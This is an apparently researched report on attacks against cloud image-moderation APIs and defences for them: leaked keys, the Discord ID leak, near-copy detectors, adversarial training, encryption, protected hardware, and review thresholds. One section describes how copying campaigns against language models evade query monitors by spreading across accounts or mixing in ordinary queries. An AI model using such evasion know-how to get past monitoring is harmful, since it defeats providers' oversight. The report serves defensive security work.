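Google first told the team that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug in December 2025, after the team showed it examples from Google's own websites, and began to block the exposed keys from accessing Gemini. It also said that new keys from its AI Studio tool would work only with Gemini by default, and that it planned to notify customers whose keys had leaked. On February 2, 2026, it was still working on the underlying cause.

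### Identity photographs at Discord's contractor

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had obtained images from its customer-support system. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reports that the leak may have included government ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. The intruder also obtained names, email addresses, some billing details and messages with support staff, and tried to extort money from Discord.

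No evidence connects a cloud vision API with this leak. According to Discord, its contractor 5CA used the photographs to review the appeals, and Discord responded by cutting off the contractor's access to its ticketing system. The case is still relevant to automated moderation, because sites that let people challenge a machine's decision, or that send uncertain pictures to reviewers, have to store those pictures. Even if the API provider deletes its copy within seconds, that does not protect the copy attached to a support ticket.

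The companies dispute who was responsible. Discord called the incident a breach of 5CA, its contractor. In its *Holding statement regarding Security Incident*, 5CA said that the attack took place outside its systems and that its preliminary findings pointed to human error by one employee working for its client. Both accounts could be true if the intruder got into Discord's ticketing system through that employee's access. But SecurityWeek reported that 5CA also said it had not handled government IDs for Discord, which directly contradicts Discord's account. Neither company has published enough to settle the dispute.

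According to SecurityWeek, the attackers claimed a much larger number of photographs, 2,185,151, totalling 1.5 terabytes. That is about 700 kilobytes each, a normal size for a phone photograph, so the two figures are consistent with each other. But the claim would mean about 31 photographs for each of the 70,000 users Discord counted. The attackers may have counted every image in the support system or exaggerated to increase the pressure to pay, or Discord may have undercounted. Discord's figure is safer to cite, as long as readers know that it comes from the company that suffered the leak.

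Discord later tried another outside firm, Persona, to verify identities. Fortune (2026) reported that information from the small group of users in the trial could be stored for up to seven days. A limit like this considerably reduces the damage from a leak. If photographs arrive at a steady rate, a system that keeps them for a week exposes about one-fiftieth as many to an intruder as one that keeps them for a year.

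### Incidents that public records miss

Until recently, cloud providers often fixed flaws in their own services without publishing anything, since customers had no update to install. According to BeyondMachines, Microsoft committed in June 2024 to publishing such flaws. The Azure AI Face record appeared seven months later. The catalogue therefore lists fewer flaws in hosted services for earlier years than there were. It can also make a provider that publishes its flaws look worse than one that doesn't.

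Some leaks are also more likely to become public than others. A company may never discover that someone copied its images. If it does, European law generally requires it to tell the regulator within 72 hours, but it must tell the people affected only when the risk to them is high, and regulators don't routinely publish these reports. Extortion makes publicity more likely because the attackers gain from it, whereas an employee who secretly looks through flagged pictures has good reason to hide it.

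Leon's count of 2,863 exposed Google keys is similarly incomplete. It is a minimum because Common Crawl covers only part of the public web and none of the pages behind a login. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many keys the team could have found.

The same difficulty applies to every incident in these records, because nobody publishes a list of the businesses that used a vision service for a year and had no trouble. Even with a good list, the risk would be quite uncertain. Suppose a researcher followed 100 businesses that used a vision service for a year and found no leaks. If each business had a 3% risk of a leak that year, independent of the others, the chance of seeing no leaks would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The researcher could be fairly confident that the risk was below 3%, but couldn't rule out 2%.

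## Trials of technical defences

Researchers can test directly how much a particular defence helps, which they can't learn from records of past incidents. However, they can only test it under conditions they choose. The most useful trials include an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to evade it, because real attackers can also read the published research.

Some defences protect the provider's model, and others keep the customer's pictures private, sometimes even from the provider. Neither kind does much about stolen credentials, because a thief's requests appear to come from the customer.

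### Looking for near-copies

An attacker who builds an adversarial example through repeated queries has to send thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which most honest customers have no reason to do. A provider can fingerprint each image, compare the fingerprint with those of recent images, and flag an account that sends many near-copies.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector of this kind. It divides every pixel value by 50 and drops the remainder, so 120 and 122 both become 2 and most faint changes disappear. Before dividing, it shifts the values by secret random amounts so that an attacker can't tell where the boundaries lie. It then puts all the values in one row and slides a window along it. For a picture 224 pixels square, the row has 150,528 values, and a window of 50 values can sit in 150,479 positions.

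Blacklight turns the contents of each window into a hash, a number that changes completely if anything in the window changes. It sorts the hashes numerically and keeps the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint. Unrelated pictures should have almost no hashes in common, so Blacklight flags a new picture if it shares more than 25 with any earlier one. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB.

Earlier detectors compared each picture only with others from the same account. Li, Shan and colleagues tried two of them against an attacker who switched to a new account after each ban, and the attacks succeeded exactly as often as without a detector. Blacklight therefore compares each picture with those from every account. It also rejects flagged queries instead of closing accounts, so an honest customer loses one answer if there is a false alarm.

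Researchers tested the Blacklight defence by running eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier, 500 times each, with a limit of 100,000 queries. The attacks' success rates ranged from 20% to 100% without Blacklight and fell to zero with it. Blacklight usually detected an attack after two to eight queries, although the slowest detection took 42.

Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet photographs and 1.74% of frames from YouTube videos. At the lower rate, a site that submits a million pictures a month would get no answer for about 3,700 of them. The rate could be higher for moderation, because people often repost the same meme with a different crop or compression, and some of these versions may look like an attack.

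The researchers also tested attackers who knew how Blacklight worked, including its exact settings, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. A provider has to clear the fingerprints from time to time, so an attacker could pause after each refusal and resume when the database was empty. With daily clearing, the fastest attack of this kind on small pictures would have taken about three years. But later researchers found ways to weaken detectors like this one.

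### Telling an attack from a security camera

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) retested Blacklight with harmless pictures that resemble one another. The table gives their results for sequences of 50 ImageNet-sized pictures. The retuned version of Blacklight uses settings they chose to improve overall accuracy.

| Sequences flagged, out of 100 | Blacklight | Blacklight, retuned | Lee and colleagues' detector |
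|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Random pictures | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with varying random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Stills from a camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The 18 flagged sequences of random pictures are consistent with the earlier result. If one flagged picture is enough to flag a sequence, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per picture would flag about 18% of 50-picture sequences (1 − 0.996⁵⁰). The camera stills are a more serious problem. Their background hardly changes, so a business that sends frames from a security camera could keep setting off false alarms. Retuning removed these false alarms, but Blacklight then missed most of the attacks.

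The new detector first finds similar pictures, then adds a second check by looking at the scores the model gave them. During an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score tends to drift as the attacker makes progress. The scores for the camera stills moved up and down without a trend. The Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical procedure, measures whether the scores in a sequence are related to earlier ones.

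Lee and colleagues also tried an existing attack that adapts its queries to a detector. It failed on every picture, with up to 50,000 queries each. But the trial used only 20 pictures from each of two collections and tested only the first check, for similar pictures, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who knows about the second check.

Detectors of this kind also affect privacy, because the provider has to store some information about every picture. Nobody can turn Blacklight's fingerprints back into pictures, but the provider could still use them to tell that two customers had sent the same image.

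### Looking for someone who is copying the model

A customer who is copying a model usually sends many different pictures, so a search for near-identical images may find nothing. Rounding the confidence scores barely hinders copying either. The provider can instead check whether a customer's queries, taken together, differ from ordinary traffic.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested this idea on text queries to language models. Their software turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a batch of 1,500 new queries with batches of ordinary ones:

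difference = similarity within the new batch + similarity within the ordinary batch − 2 × similarity between the batches

Each term is an average over pairs of queries. Suppose pairs of ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.5. A new batch of ordinary queries gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0. A long run of medical exam questions might have an average similarity of 0.7 with one another but only 0.4 with ordinary queries. The difference is then 0.7 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4, or 0.4.

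The software compares ordinary batches with one another and sets the alarm threshold so that 95% of the differences fall below it. The provider therefore doesn't need any examples of attacks.

The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches and caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It also caught 93.7% of batches in which the attacker had sent a tenth of the queries, but only 59.0% when the share was a twentieth. The detector needed large batches to work. In a smaller set of trials, again with a twentieth of the queries from an attacker, it caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries and 1.2% of batches of 100.

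Waiting for a full batch of queries could make the detector too slow to protect a simple vision service. Yu and colleagues needed only 1,500 queries to copy Clarifai's moderator, so they would have finished before the detector had a full batch from their account.

Liu and colleagues included one trial with attackers who chose queries to avoid the detector. When their queries made up 5% of the traffic, the detection rate fell from 84% to as low as 70%. Avoiding the detector also reduced the accuracy of the attackers' copy of the model from 76% to 67%. The trial used a single task, judging whether film reviews were positive, and the researchers acknowledge that a stronger attacker might do better.

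False alarms were more common on real traffic. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) applied the same kind of test to a public log of chatbot conversations, with the threshold set to produce false alarms 1% of the time. The actual rate was 11.6%. Ordinary users often send similar queries without coordinating, for example when hundreds of students ask about the same homework, and users' interests change from week to week. Liu and colleagues took their calibration and test queries from the same collections, so they did not test their detector on such changes.

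Khilar built another detector, which looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift together. On 17 later weeks of conversations, it raised false alarms about 2% of the time and caught an undisguised copying campaign every week. When half of the campaign's queries were ordinary questions, it caught the campaign between 50% and 96% of the time, depending on the set-up. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced much poorer copies, which achieved at most 42% of the improvement from an undisguised campaign.

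These results apply only when copiers make up a large share of the accounts. In the main trials, they made up at least 14%. When the share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. If a copier ran 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts, the share would be 0.05%.

Harmless testing can also look like copying. When Khilar simulated a customer running a standard set of test questions from ten accounts, the detectors flagged the customer about as often as they flagged a copier. A business that regularly checks a vision service with a fixed set of pictures could be flagged in the same way. Khilar calls query monitoring "a filter, not a wall", which seems fair even for language models.

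Neither Khilar nor Liu and colleagues tested image queries. Vision services may be harder to monitor in one respect, because many honest customers send only one kind of picture. A shoe shop's photographs would look unusual next to the provider's overall traffic. The provider could compare them with the shop's earlier pictures, but a new customer has none.

Wang and Luan classify monitoring as a passive defence, which supplies evidence of copying but doesn't prevent it. The same category includes watermarks, which a provider builds into a model's answers to particular inputs. If a suspect model gives the same answers, the provider has evidence that someone copied its model, which may help in a lawsuit.

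### Attacks that monitoring cannot see

Monitoring can detect an attack only if the attacker has to query the service. In transfer attacks from a surrogate, such as those by Jia and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues, the service may receive only the finished picture. The provider then has no near-copies to compare it with, and one picture barely changes the statistics of a large batch.

Li, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that Blacklight can't detect such attacks. An attacker who tests several versions through the service gives a detector slightly more evidence, but that may still be only a handful of queries. Monitoring also doesn't help with files that appear differently to people and services, though a site can often handle these by normalising them.

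The provider therefore has to make the model itself harder to fool. The most widely studied method is adversarial training, in which the training program attacks its own model. It looks for the parameters θ that make this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ max over δ of loss(F(Xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here F is the model, Xᵢ is a training picture, and yᵢ is its correct label. The loss grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each picture, the program first searches for the perturbation δ, within the limit ε, that increases the loss most. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the model gives the right label despite that perturbation. Training takes considerably longer than usual because the program must carry out an attack at every step.

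Adversarially trained models usually do worse on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the drop in accuracy for 186 published models, including 30 trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet models correctly labelled 73.1% of ordinary pictures on average, 8.5 percentage points less than networks of the same design without adversarial training. The differences ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Under attack, the adversarially trained models were right 46.7% of the time.

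These figures give a rough idea of when the method is worthwhile. Suppose a normal model labels 81.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and no adversarial ones, and a share *p* of the pictures are adversarial. The trained model makes fewer mistakes overall if

73.1(1 − *p*) + 46.7*p* > 81.6(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* has to be above about 15%. Few sites are likely to face that many attacks. A provider might still accept the loss if one missed picture did far more harm than several ordinary mistakes, as it might for violent extremism. The numbers could also be quite different for a moderation detector, which chooses among far fewer labels than an ImageNet classifier.

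The attack program in these tests could use the models' parameters, which gave it more information than any API customer has. But it could change each pixel value by only 4 of the 255 brightness levels. Jia and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 levels, and people could still recognise the pictures. A model that resists changes of 4 levels may not resist changes of 16.

Adversarial training may also not help against simple colour changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that adversarial training made ResNet-50 networks better at handling changes in structure but not in colour. Across 36 vision models, a tenfold increase in training data lowered attack success by 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%.

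A provider can combine adversarial training with monitoring, since each covers attacks that the other misses. Li, Shan and colleagues tested this combination on three adversarially trained networks, using Blacklight for monitoring. Both a surrogate attack and their repeated-query attacks failed every time. However, the test used tiny images in ten categories, and its surrogate attack dated from 2017 and was much weaker than those researchers have used against commercial models this year.

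### Computing on encrypted pictures

Neither monitoring nor adversarial training protects a customer's images. Ordinary encryption protects an image on its way to the provider, but the provider has to decrypt the image before a model can label it. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the customer can read.

A simple version works for addition. Suppose a phone uses a server to add 4 and 5 without revealing either number. The phone picks two secret random numbers from 0 to 99, say 71 and 45. It adds 71 to 4 and 45 to 5, and sends the results, 75 and 50. The server adds these to get 125 and keeps only the last two digits, 25. The phone adds its secret numbers to get 116 and also keeps only the last two digits, 16. It subtracts 16 from 25 and gets 9.

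The server had only 75 and 50, which could stand for any two numbers in the range. Practical schemes are more complicated and also let the server multiply encrypted numbers by its own numbers. It can then measure how well an encrypted list matches one of its own lists by multiplying the corresponding entries and adding the results.

Apple uses this method in Enhanced Visual Search, a feature of its Photos app introduced in 2024 that recognises landmarks. According to Apple, a model on the phone first looks for a part of the photo that might show a landmark. It turns that part into a list of numbers, which the phone encrypts and sends to Apple. The server compares the encrypted list with its lists for known landmarks and returns encrypted similarity scores. The phone decrypts the scores and chooses the best match.

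The photo never leaves the phone, and Apple's server can't read the list or the result. Apple can see which group of landmarks is being searched, because the phone sends the group's number unencrypted. To keep Apple from connecting this number to a person, the phone sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. Phones also send some fake requests, so Apple can't tell whether any particular request is real.

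Apple divides its landmarks into groups to reduce computation. The server has to compare the encrypted list with every landmark in the group, because comparing it only with likely matches would reveal what the photo showed. Encryption also makes the data much larger. With typical settings, an encrypted message contains two lists of 4,096 large numbers and takes up roughly 50 kilobytes, while the original list might need only a few hundred bytes.

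Running a full image network on encrypted pictures would take far more computation than landmark search, which needs one round of multiplication and addition for each comparison. A network has dozens of layers, with steps between them that homomorphic encryption handles poorly. Researchers have run small networks on encrypted pictures, but generally at a tiny fraction of the normal speed. The cloud vision APIs of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba take ordinary image files.

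Homomorphic encryption reduces the risk that customers' images are exposed. Cryptographers design such schemes assuming that an attacker knows everything about the method except the secret key, so publishing the details shouldn't weaken them. But the encryption doesn't show that the server did the calculation correctly or that people agreed to the processing. Some users objected in December 2024 when they discovered that Apple had switched on landmark search by default.

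The same encryption would also make an attacker who sends repeated queries somewhat harder to detect, because a provider that can't read the pictures can't fingerprint them to look for near-copies.

### Protected hardware

Confidential computing is much faster than processing encrypted pictures because the server works on the decrypted picture inside protected hardware. The processor encrypts the program's memory and prevents other software on the machine from reading it. This is meant to stop even the provider's administrators from seeing the picture.

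The customer also needs to know that the right program is running. When the server starts the program, the hardware computes a hash of the code, signs it with a secret key stored in the chip, and sends the result to the customer's device. The device sends the picture only if the signature is valid and the hash is on a list of approved programs. It encrypts the picture so that only that program can open it. This procedure, called remote attestation, gives customers evidence that a contract can't provide.

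Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple promises to delete the data after answering each request and to give its staff no way to look inside a running server. It publishes the software in a public log, and an iPhone will send data only to a server whose software appears there. Outside researchers can inspect the code, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

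Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models in protected hardware for features on Pixel phones. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system before launch. NCC Group found that the timing of messages through the relay that hides users' internet addresses could identify some users under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once.

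Both systems mainly serve the companies' own apps, so a business can't assume that pictures it sends to Google Cloud Vision get the same protection. Attestation proves only which code is running, so the device's checks will still succeed if the approved code has a flaw that leaks pictures.

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat protected hardware from Intel and AMD. In three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, they placed a small device between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the other two.

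All three attacks exploited the way the processors encrypt memory. The same value at the same location always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets from them. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that the hardware uses for attestation. With such a key, a dishonest operator could run any software and sign a statement that it was the approved program. The customer's device would accept the statement and send the picture.

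An intruder on the internet couldn't carry out these attacks. Intel and AMD say that their protections don't cover physical attacks. But many customers want confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the company that runs the data centre, whose staff can reach the machines.

The researchers did not attack Apple's or Google's systems. Their results are more relevant to Google's, which relies partly on AMD hardware. Apple uses its own chips and says it photographs each server's components in detail before sealing the case and switching on a tamper sensor. These precautions would make it harder to add a device unnoticed, but Apple carries them out itself. Protected hardware therefore protects well against a remote intruder or a curious employee without access to the building, but less well against a determined operator.

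### Classification on the phone

If the phone classifies the picture itself, no provider needs to receive a copy. *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (Siddiqui, 2026) explains that Android can already do this for nudity. When the Sensitive Content Warnings setting is on, Google Messages checks incoming and outgoing pictures and videos, blurs any that contain nudity and warns the user. The check uses SafetyCore, a system service that classifies content on the phone. Google says SafetyCore does not share the results with it.

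SafetyCore examines a picture only at an app's request. In September, code in a test version of Android 17 indicated that Google was also connecting it to the Photo Picker, the standard screen for choosing pictures to share. Other apps might then be able to warn people before they send a nude photo, without building their own detector. Google had not released the feature and might never do so.

Of the three ways to protect images, running the model on the phone requires the least trust in a remote server. It doesn't need protected hardware in a data centre or large encrypted messages. The app also doesn't need a cloud vision account for this check, so there are no credentials to steal. The main technical drawback is that the model has to be small enough to run on an ordinary phone, which may make it less accurate than a large model in the cloud.

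This may be enough for someone who turns on warnings to avoid an embarrassing mistake, since they have no reason to get around the check. It may not stop an uploader who wants to get a prohibited picture onto a website and controls the phone. Siddiqui points out that users could bypass the Photo Picker by sending a picture as a file. They could also use an altered app or upload from a computer.

On-device classification can make the model easier to attack. Every phone contains a copy of it, so a skilled user can extract the parameters and compute perturbations without a surrogate or any queries. In 2021, a developer extracted NeuralHash, Apple's software for matching pictures against known abuse images, from an iPhone's operating system, and others soon produced pairs of different pictures that it treated as the same. Siddiqui reports no trial of SafetyCore against an attacker, so it is unclear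 how hard it would be to fool. A site that has to keep prohibited pictures off its pages still needs to check uploads on a machine the uploader doesn't control.

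## Security practice for providers and customers

A hypothetical photo-sharing site receives a million uploads a month, or about 23 a minute, and checks each one with a cloud moderation detector before publishing it. At the large providers' list prices, the checks cost roughly $600 to $1,500 a month.

### Which pictures to send and what to remove

The site needs to check only pictures that other people will see. It can leave private albums unchecked until their owners share them, unless the law or its own policy requires more. Identity documents and files attached to customer support messages should never go to the moderation service.

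A site can avoid checking exact reposts twice by computing a hash of each picture and reusing the earlier verdict when an identical copy arrives. If the site receives a million uploads a month and a tenth are exact reposts, 100,000 pictures a month stay on its own servers. It should discard the stored verdicts when the provider changes its model.

Phone photos often include the location, time and device used. The detector doesn't need this information, and the location may be someone's home. The site already makes a normalised copy of each upload, so it can apply any rotation tag and then save only the pixels in that copy. It should label the request with a random number, because usernames and original file names can identify people. Blurring faces would protect people further, but the provider would then check a different picture from the one the public sees.

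The case for removing metadata is general security judgement: a provider can't leak an address it never received.

### Account, region and keys

Moderation should run in its own cloud account or project. Google Maps keys gained access to Gemini because unrelated services shared a project. SC Media's *Google Mandiant warns of exposed serverless functions as attack vector* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's security company, has seen more public-facing "serverless" functions (small programs that a cloud company runs on demand) with no login check. An attacker who breaks into one can also reach other services by stealing the token it uses to call them.

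Mandiant recommends isolating such functions in their own projects and giving each one only the permissions it needs. On the photo site, the program that handles uploads needs permission to request a verdict, but not to change thresholds or edit the library of exempted pictures.

The site should choose a region where it may lawfully send its users' pictures, and check that it hasn't selected a "global" option by mistake. If it uses AWS, it should set the training opt-out before it sends the first picture.

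Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* advises customers to keep keys out of apps, web pages and code repositories. Instead, the app sends the picture to the customer's server, which adds the key. The server should send the key in a request header, because a key in a web address is easier to steal. Google Cloud also tells customers to restrict what each key can do, delete unused keys and replace the others periodically.

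Periodic replacement alone can leave a stolen key usable for weeks. If the site changes its key every month and a thief copies it halfway through, the thief has 15 days to use it, enough to spend about $58,000 at Google's default limit and list price. A token that expires after an hour would limit the loss to about $160. Google Cloud recommends short-lived credentials for this kind of use. They help most when a credential leaks into a log or a web page, since a thief who controls the server can keep requesting new ones.

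There is good evidence that thieves use stolen keys. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites a developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a theft. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit, includes a 2024 case in which criminals used stolen credentials to offer others access to language models. The security company Sysdig estimated that this could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day for one model. The bills in Truffle Security's account are self-reported, so the exact amounts are uncertain. Both cases involve language models, which cost far more per request than image labels.

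On June 19, 2026, Google began rejecting unrestricted standard keys for Gemini. It planned to reject all standard Gemini keys by September and replace them with "auth keys", which are tied to a service account. For most other APIs, Google Cloud advises against using auth keys in production, because anyone who steals one can act as that service account. A site that uses both Gemini and Cloud Vision may therefore need a different kind of credential for each.

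The site can also reduce the damage by lowering its request limit. It sends 23 pictures a minute on average, while Google's default limit is 1,800. With a limit of 250, a thief could spend about $540 a day instead of $3,900. But the thief could also reach the lower limit more easily.

Uploaders can run up a customer's bill just by submitting images, because every upload triggers a paid query. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes attackers who send large numbers of ordinary requests for this purpose. Limiting uploads per user is a simple precaution.

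### What to log

*Input threats*, a guide from the international software-security organisation OWASP, recommends recording each request's sender, time, model version and output. The photo site should also record the threshold in use, any error, and any human reviewer's decision. At about a kilobyte per check, a month of records takes up only a gigabyte.

Logging the pictures themselves would be a mistake for this site, although OWASP says a log may also contain the input if privacy law allows. The log would become a second collection of users' pictures, including the worst ones. A hash is enough to show later which file the provider checked. The site can keep flagged pictures in a separate, restricted store until the time for appeals has passed.

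The log may reveal an account that uploads many versions of a rejected picture, but it won't reveal an account whose owner first tests the versions privately with the provider. OWASP suggests making logs tamper-evident, so that an intruder can't change them without being noticed. This is sensible general practice, but it isn't based on evidence specific to image services.

### Thresholds and the review load

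Suppose that 0.1% of the uploads are prohibited, and that the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then catches 900 prohibited pictures, misses 100 and flags 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its flags are right, although it makes the correct decision on about 99% of all pictures. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

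where *p* is the prohibited share of uploads, *c* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless pictures that it flags. The low result comes mainly from *p*. If 1% of uploads were prohibited, the same detector's flags would be right 48% of the time.

The table compares other arrangements, using invented but plausible rates and an assumed review time of 30 seconds per flagged picture. The second detector is as accurate as the first and repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms.

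| Arrangement | Caught | Missed | Harmless flagged | Flags that are right | Review hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% | 91 |
| Higher threshold (catches 75%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 750 | 250 | 1,998 | 27% | 23 |
| Lower threshold (catches 97%, wrongly flags 4%) | 970 | 30 | 39,960 | 2% | 341 |
| Review only if both detectors flag | 810 | 190 | 999 | 45% | 15 |
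| Review if either detector flags | 990 | 10 | 18,981 | 5% | 166 |

Requiring both detectors to agree saves 76 hours of work but lets through another 90 prohibited pictures. The site can avoid missing those pictures by using the second detector only to order the review queue. Reviewers would start with the 1,809 pictures that both detectors flagged, nearly half of them prohibited, and then look at the other 9,081, about 1% of them prohibited. Running the second detector only on flagged pictures would cost less than $20 a month.

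The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the two detectors miss different pictures. Both may well miss a dark or unusual picture, or one with a computed perturbation that transfers between models.

The site has to measure its own rates. AWS suggests trying several confidence thresholds on the customer's own data and comparing the results with human labels. With 200 prohibited pictures, the site could measure a 90% catch rate to within about four percentage points. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.2 points takes about 10,000 harmless pictures. The queries would cost $10 to $15 in total, though labelling the pictures would take longer than running them. The test should cover each category separately, since detectors have historically missed far more violence than nudity. It should also include copies of the pictures with altered colours and added noise.

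### When a person looks

Amazon's review tool can select pictures for human review by confidence score or at random. An example in AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition* sends a picture to a reviewer if one nudity label scores between 90 and 99. The photo site could use a similar range, automatically blocking pictures that score above it and publishing those that score below it. It would need to set the lower limit from its own test, because an attacker only has to push a picture's score just below that limit to get it published.

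Random checks of published pictures find few prohibited ones. Under the first arrangement in the table, the 989,110 unflagged pictures contain 100 prohibited ones, or about one in 9,900. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of them would find none about 90% of the time. The site would have to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It will learn more by checking pictures that scored just below the threshold and by making it easy for users to report prohibited pictures.

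The choice of reviewers affects privacy. According to AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI*, customers can use their own staff, prescreened outside companies or Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. A site that has limited what its provider may keep would undo much of that protection by showing its most sensitive pictures to a changing group of strangers on Mechanical Turk. Its own staff or a contractor with strict deletion rules would be safer, though the Discord leak involved a support contractor.

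The software saves more review work when the site trusts its negative results more. In the invented example, reviewers look at only 1% of uploads. AWS quotes the Japanese fashion company ZOZO, which says that Rekognition cut its manual review by up to 40%. A customer's endorsement on a sales page is weak evidence, but 40% is a more cautious figure to plan with when a site first adopts a detector.

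### Failures and updates

If the service doesn't respond, the site should hold the picture and try again. A three-hour outage would leave about 4,200 pictures waiting, which the site could clear in under 20 minutes even with a cap of 250 requests a minute. If the service can't read a file, the site should reject it and ask for another format.

During a longer outage, switching to another provider under a standby contract is safer than publishing pictures from established accounts and checking them later, as long as the site has tested separate thresholds for that provider. Yuan and colleagues found that attackers can hijack established accounts.

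The site can catch unannounced changes by submitting the same 1,000 labelled pictures every day, for $1 to $1.50 a day, and comparing each answer with the previous day's. It should tell the provider about this test so that query monitoring doesn't flag it as model copying.

A bad model update could overwhelm the reviewers. If the detector began to flag 79% of harmless pictures, as SafeSearch did in HUMAN Protocol's small test with mice, the photo site would get about 790,000 false alarms a month, which would take roughly 6,600 hours to review. An alert on the hourly number of flags would catch this within a morning. The site could then switch back to the old model, if the provider still offers it.

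### What the provider should do

Customers can't inspect how well a provider separates their custom models, lists of blocked and exempted images, and cached results from those of other customers. Even a shared cache of recent results could leak information, because an unusually fast reply might reveal that someone else had already submitted the same image. Microsoft's own rating of the Azure AI Face flaw suggests this concern is realistic. Outside audits and well-paid bug bounties are the best checks available.

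Rate limits are a weak defence against a paying attacker. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query a minute, but it would take less than six minutes at Google's default limit. The provider can't lower the limit to one a minute without cutting off customers like the photo site, and even a limit of 23 a minute would let the attack finish in about seven hours. OWASP acknowledges that attackers can use several accounts and that transfer attacks may need no queries. The provider could start new accounts with low limits and raise them as customers build up a history, but it would still need query monitoring, which has weaknesses that trials have found.

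Every response should include the version of the model that produced it. Before an update, the provider should give customers notice, a period in which they can use either version, and the measured changes in misses and false alarms. Google's 90-day notice for SafeSearch offered the first two. The case for such notices is stronger than for most of the other duties because repeated tests of live services have found so many changed answers.

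When the provider repairs a flaw in a hosted service, customers need to know when the flaw began and whether the provider searched its logs for misuse. They can't decide from a severity score whether to warn their users. The provider also needs staff who can recognise an unusual report, as Google at first failed to do with Leon's.

Customers should have a way to report wrong verdicts, but the provider should have people check the reports before training on them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes "label flipping", in which an attacker supplies training examples with false labels. A group of accounts could do this by reporting prohibited pictures as false alarms until the detector learned to pass them. The provider should also ask for separate permission to keep the reported pictures.

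### How official guidance compares

The report by Vassilev and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary guide that classifies attacks and defences but doesn't say how much risk a business should accept. It is most useful for its candid assessment of defences against adversarial examples. Researchers have proposed many, but the report names only three types that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification.

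Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer, which can provide a mathematical guarantee against small enough perturbations. With 100 copies per picture, the photo site's million uploads would require 100 million runs of the model. Formal verification proves that no perturbation within a set limit can change an answer, but it is difficult to apply to large networks. According to the report, determined attackers trying to copy a model can get around both query limits and detection.

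According to the NIST report, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and Google's default limit would allow 1,000 in 33 seconds. But Wu and colleagues found that attacks limited to that many queries succeeded much less often when a web service decoded and resized the files.

ATLAS also helps show whether anyone has used an attack outside a laboratory. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced grades for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, and "Realized", the highest grade, means that real attackers have used it. The July 2026 edition of ATLAS lists stolen accounts, evasion and model extraction as "Realized", but membership inference only as "Feasible".

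These grades apply to AI systems of all kinds. Evasion, for example, includes deepfakes that defeat identity checks, so a "Realized" grade doesn't show that anyone has copied a cloud vision model or evaded one with a computed perturbation. The closest case in ATLAS involves a commercial detector that examines pictures of web pages for signs of fraud. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered, mostly with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring. The altered logos got past the brand-recognition component, but other components caught the pages, which supports using several different checks. The case doesn't show how many altered pages the detector confidently accepted, because the samples included only those it had marked uncertain.

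OWASP gives the most practical instructions and states the limits of each control, but it mostly supports its advice with reasoning rather than measurements. The research organisation RAND similarly matches controls to threats, such as restricted access to a model as a protection against model theft. This matching gives a reason to expect that a control will help, but doesn't measure how much.

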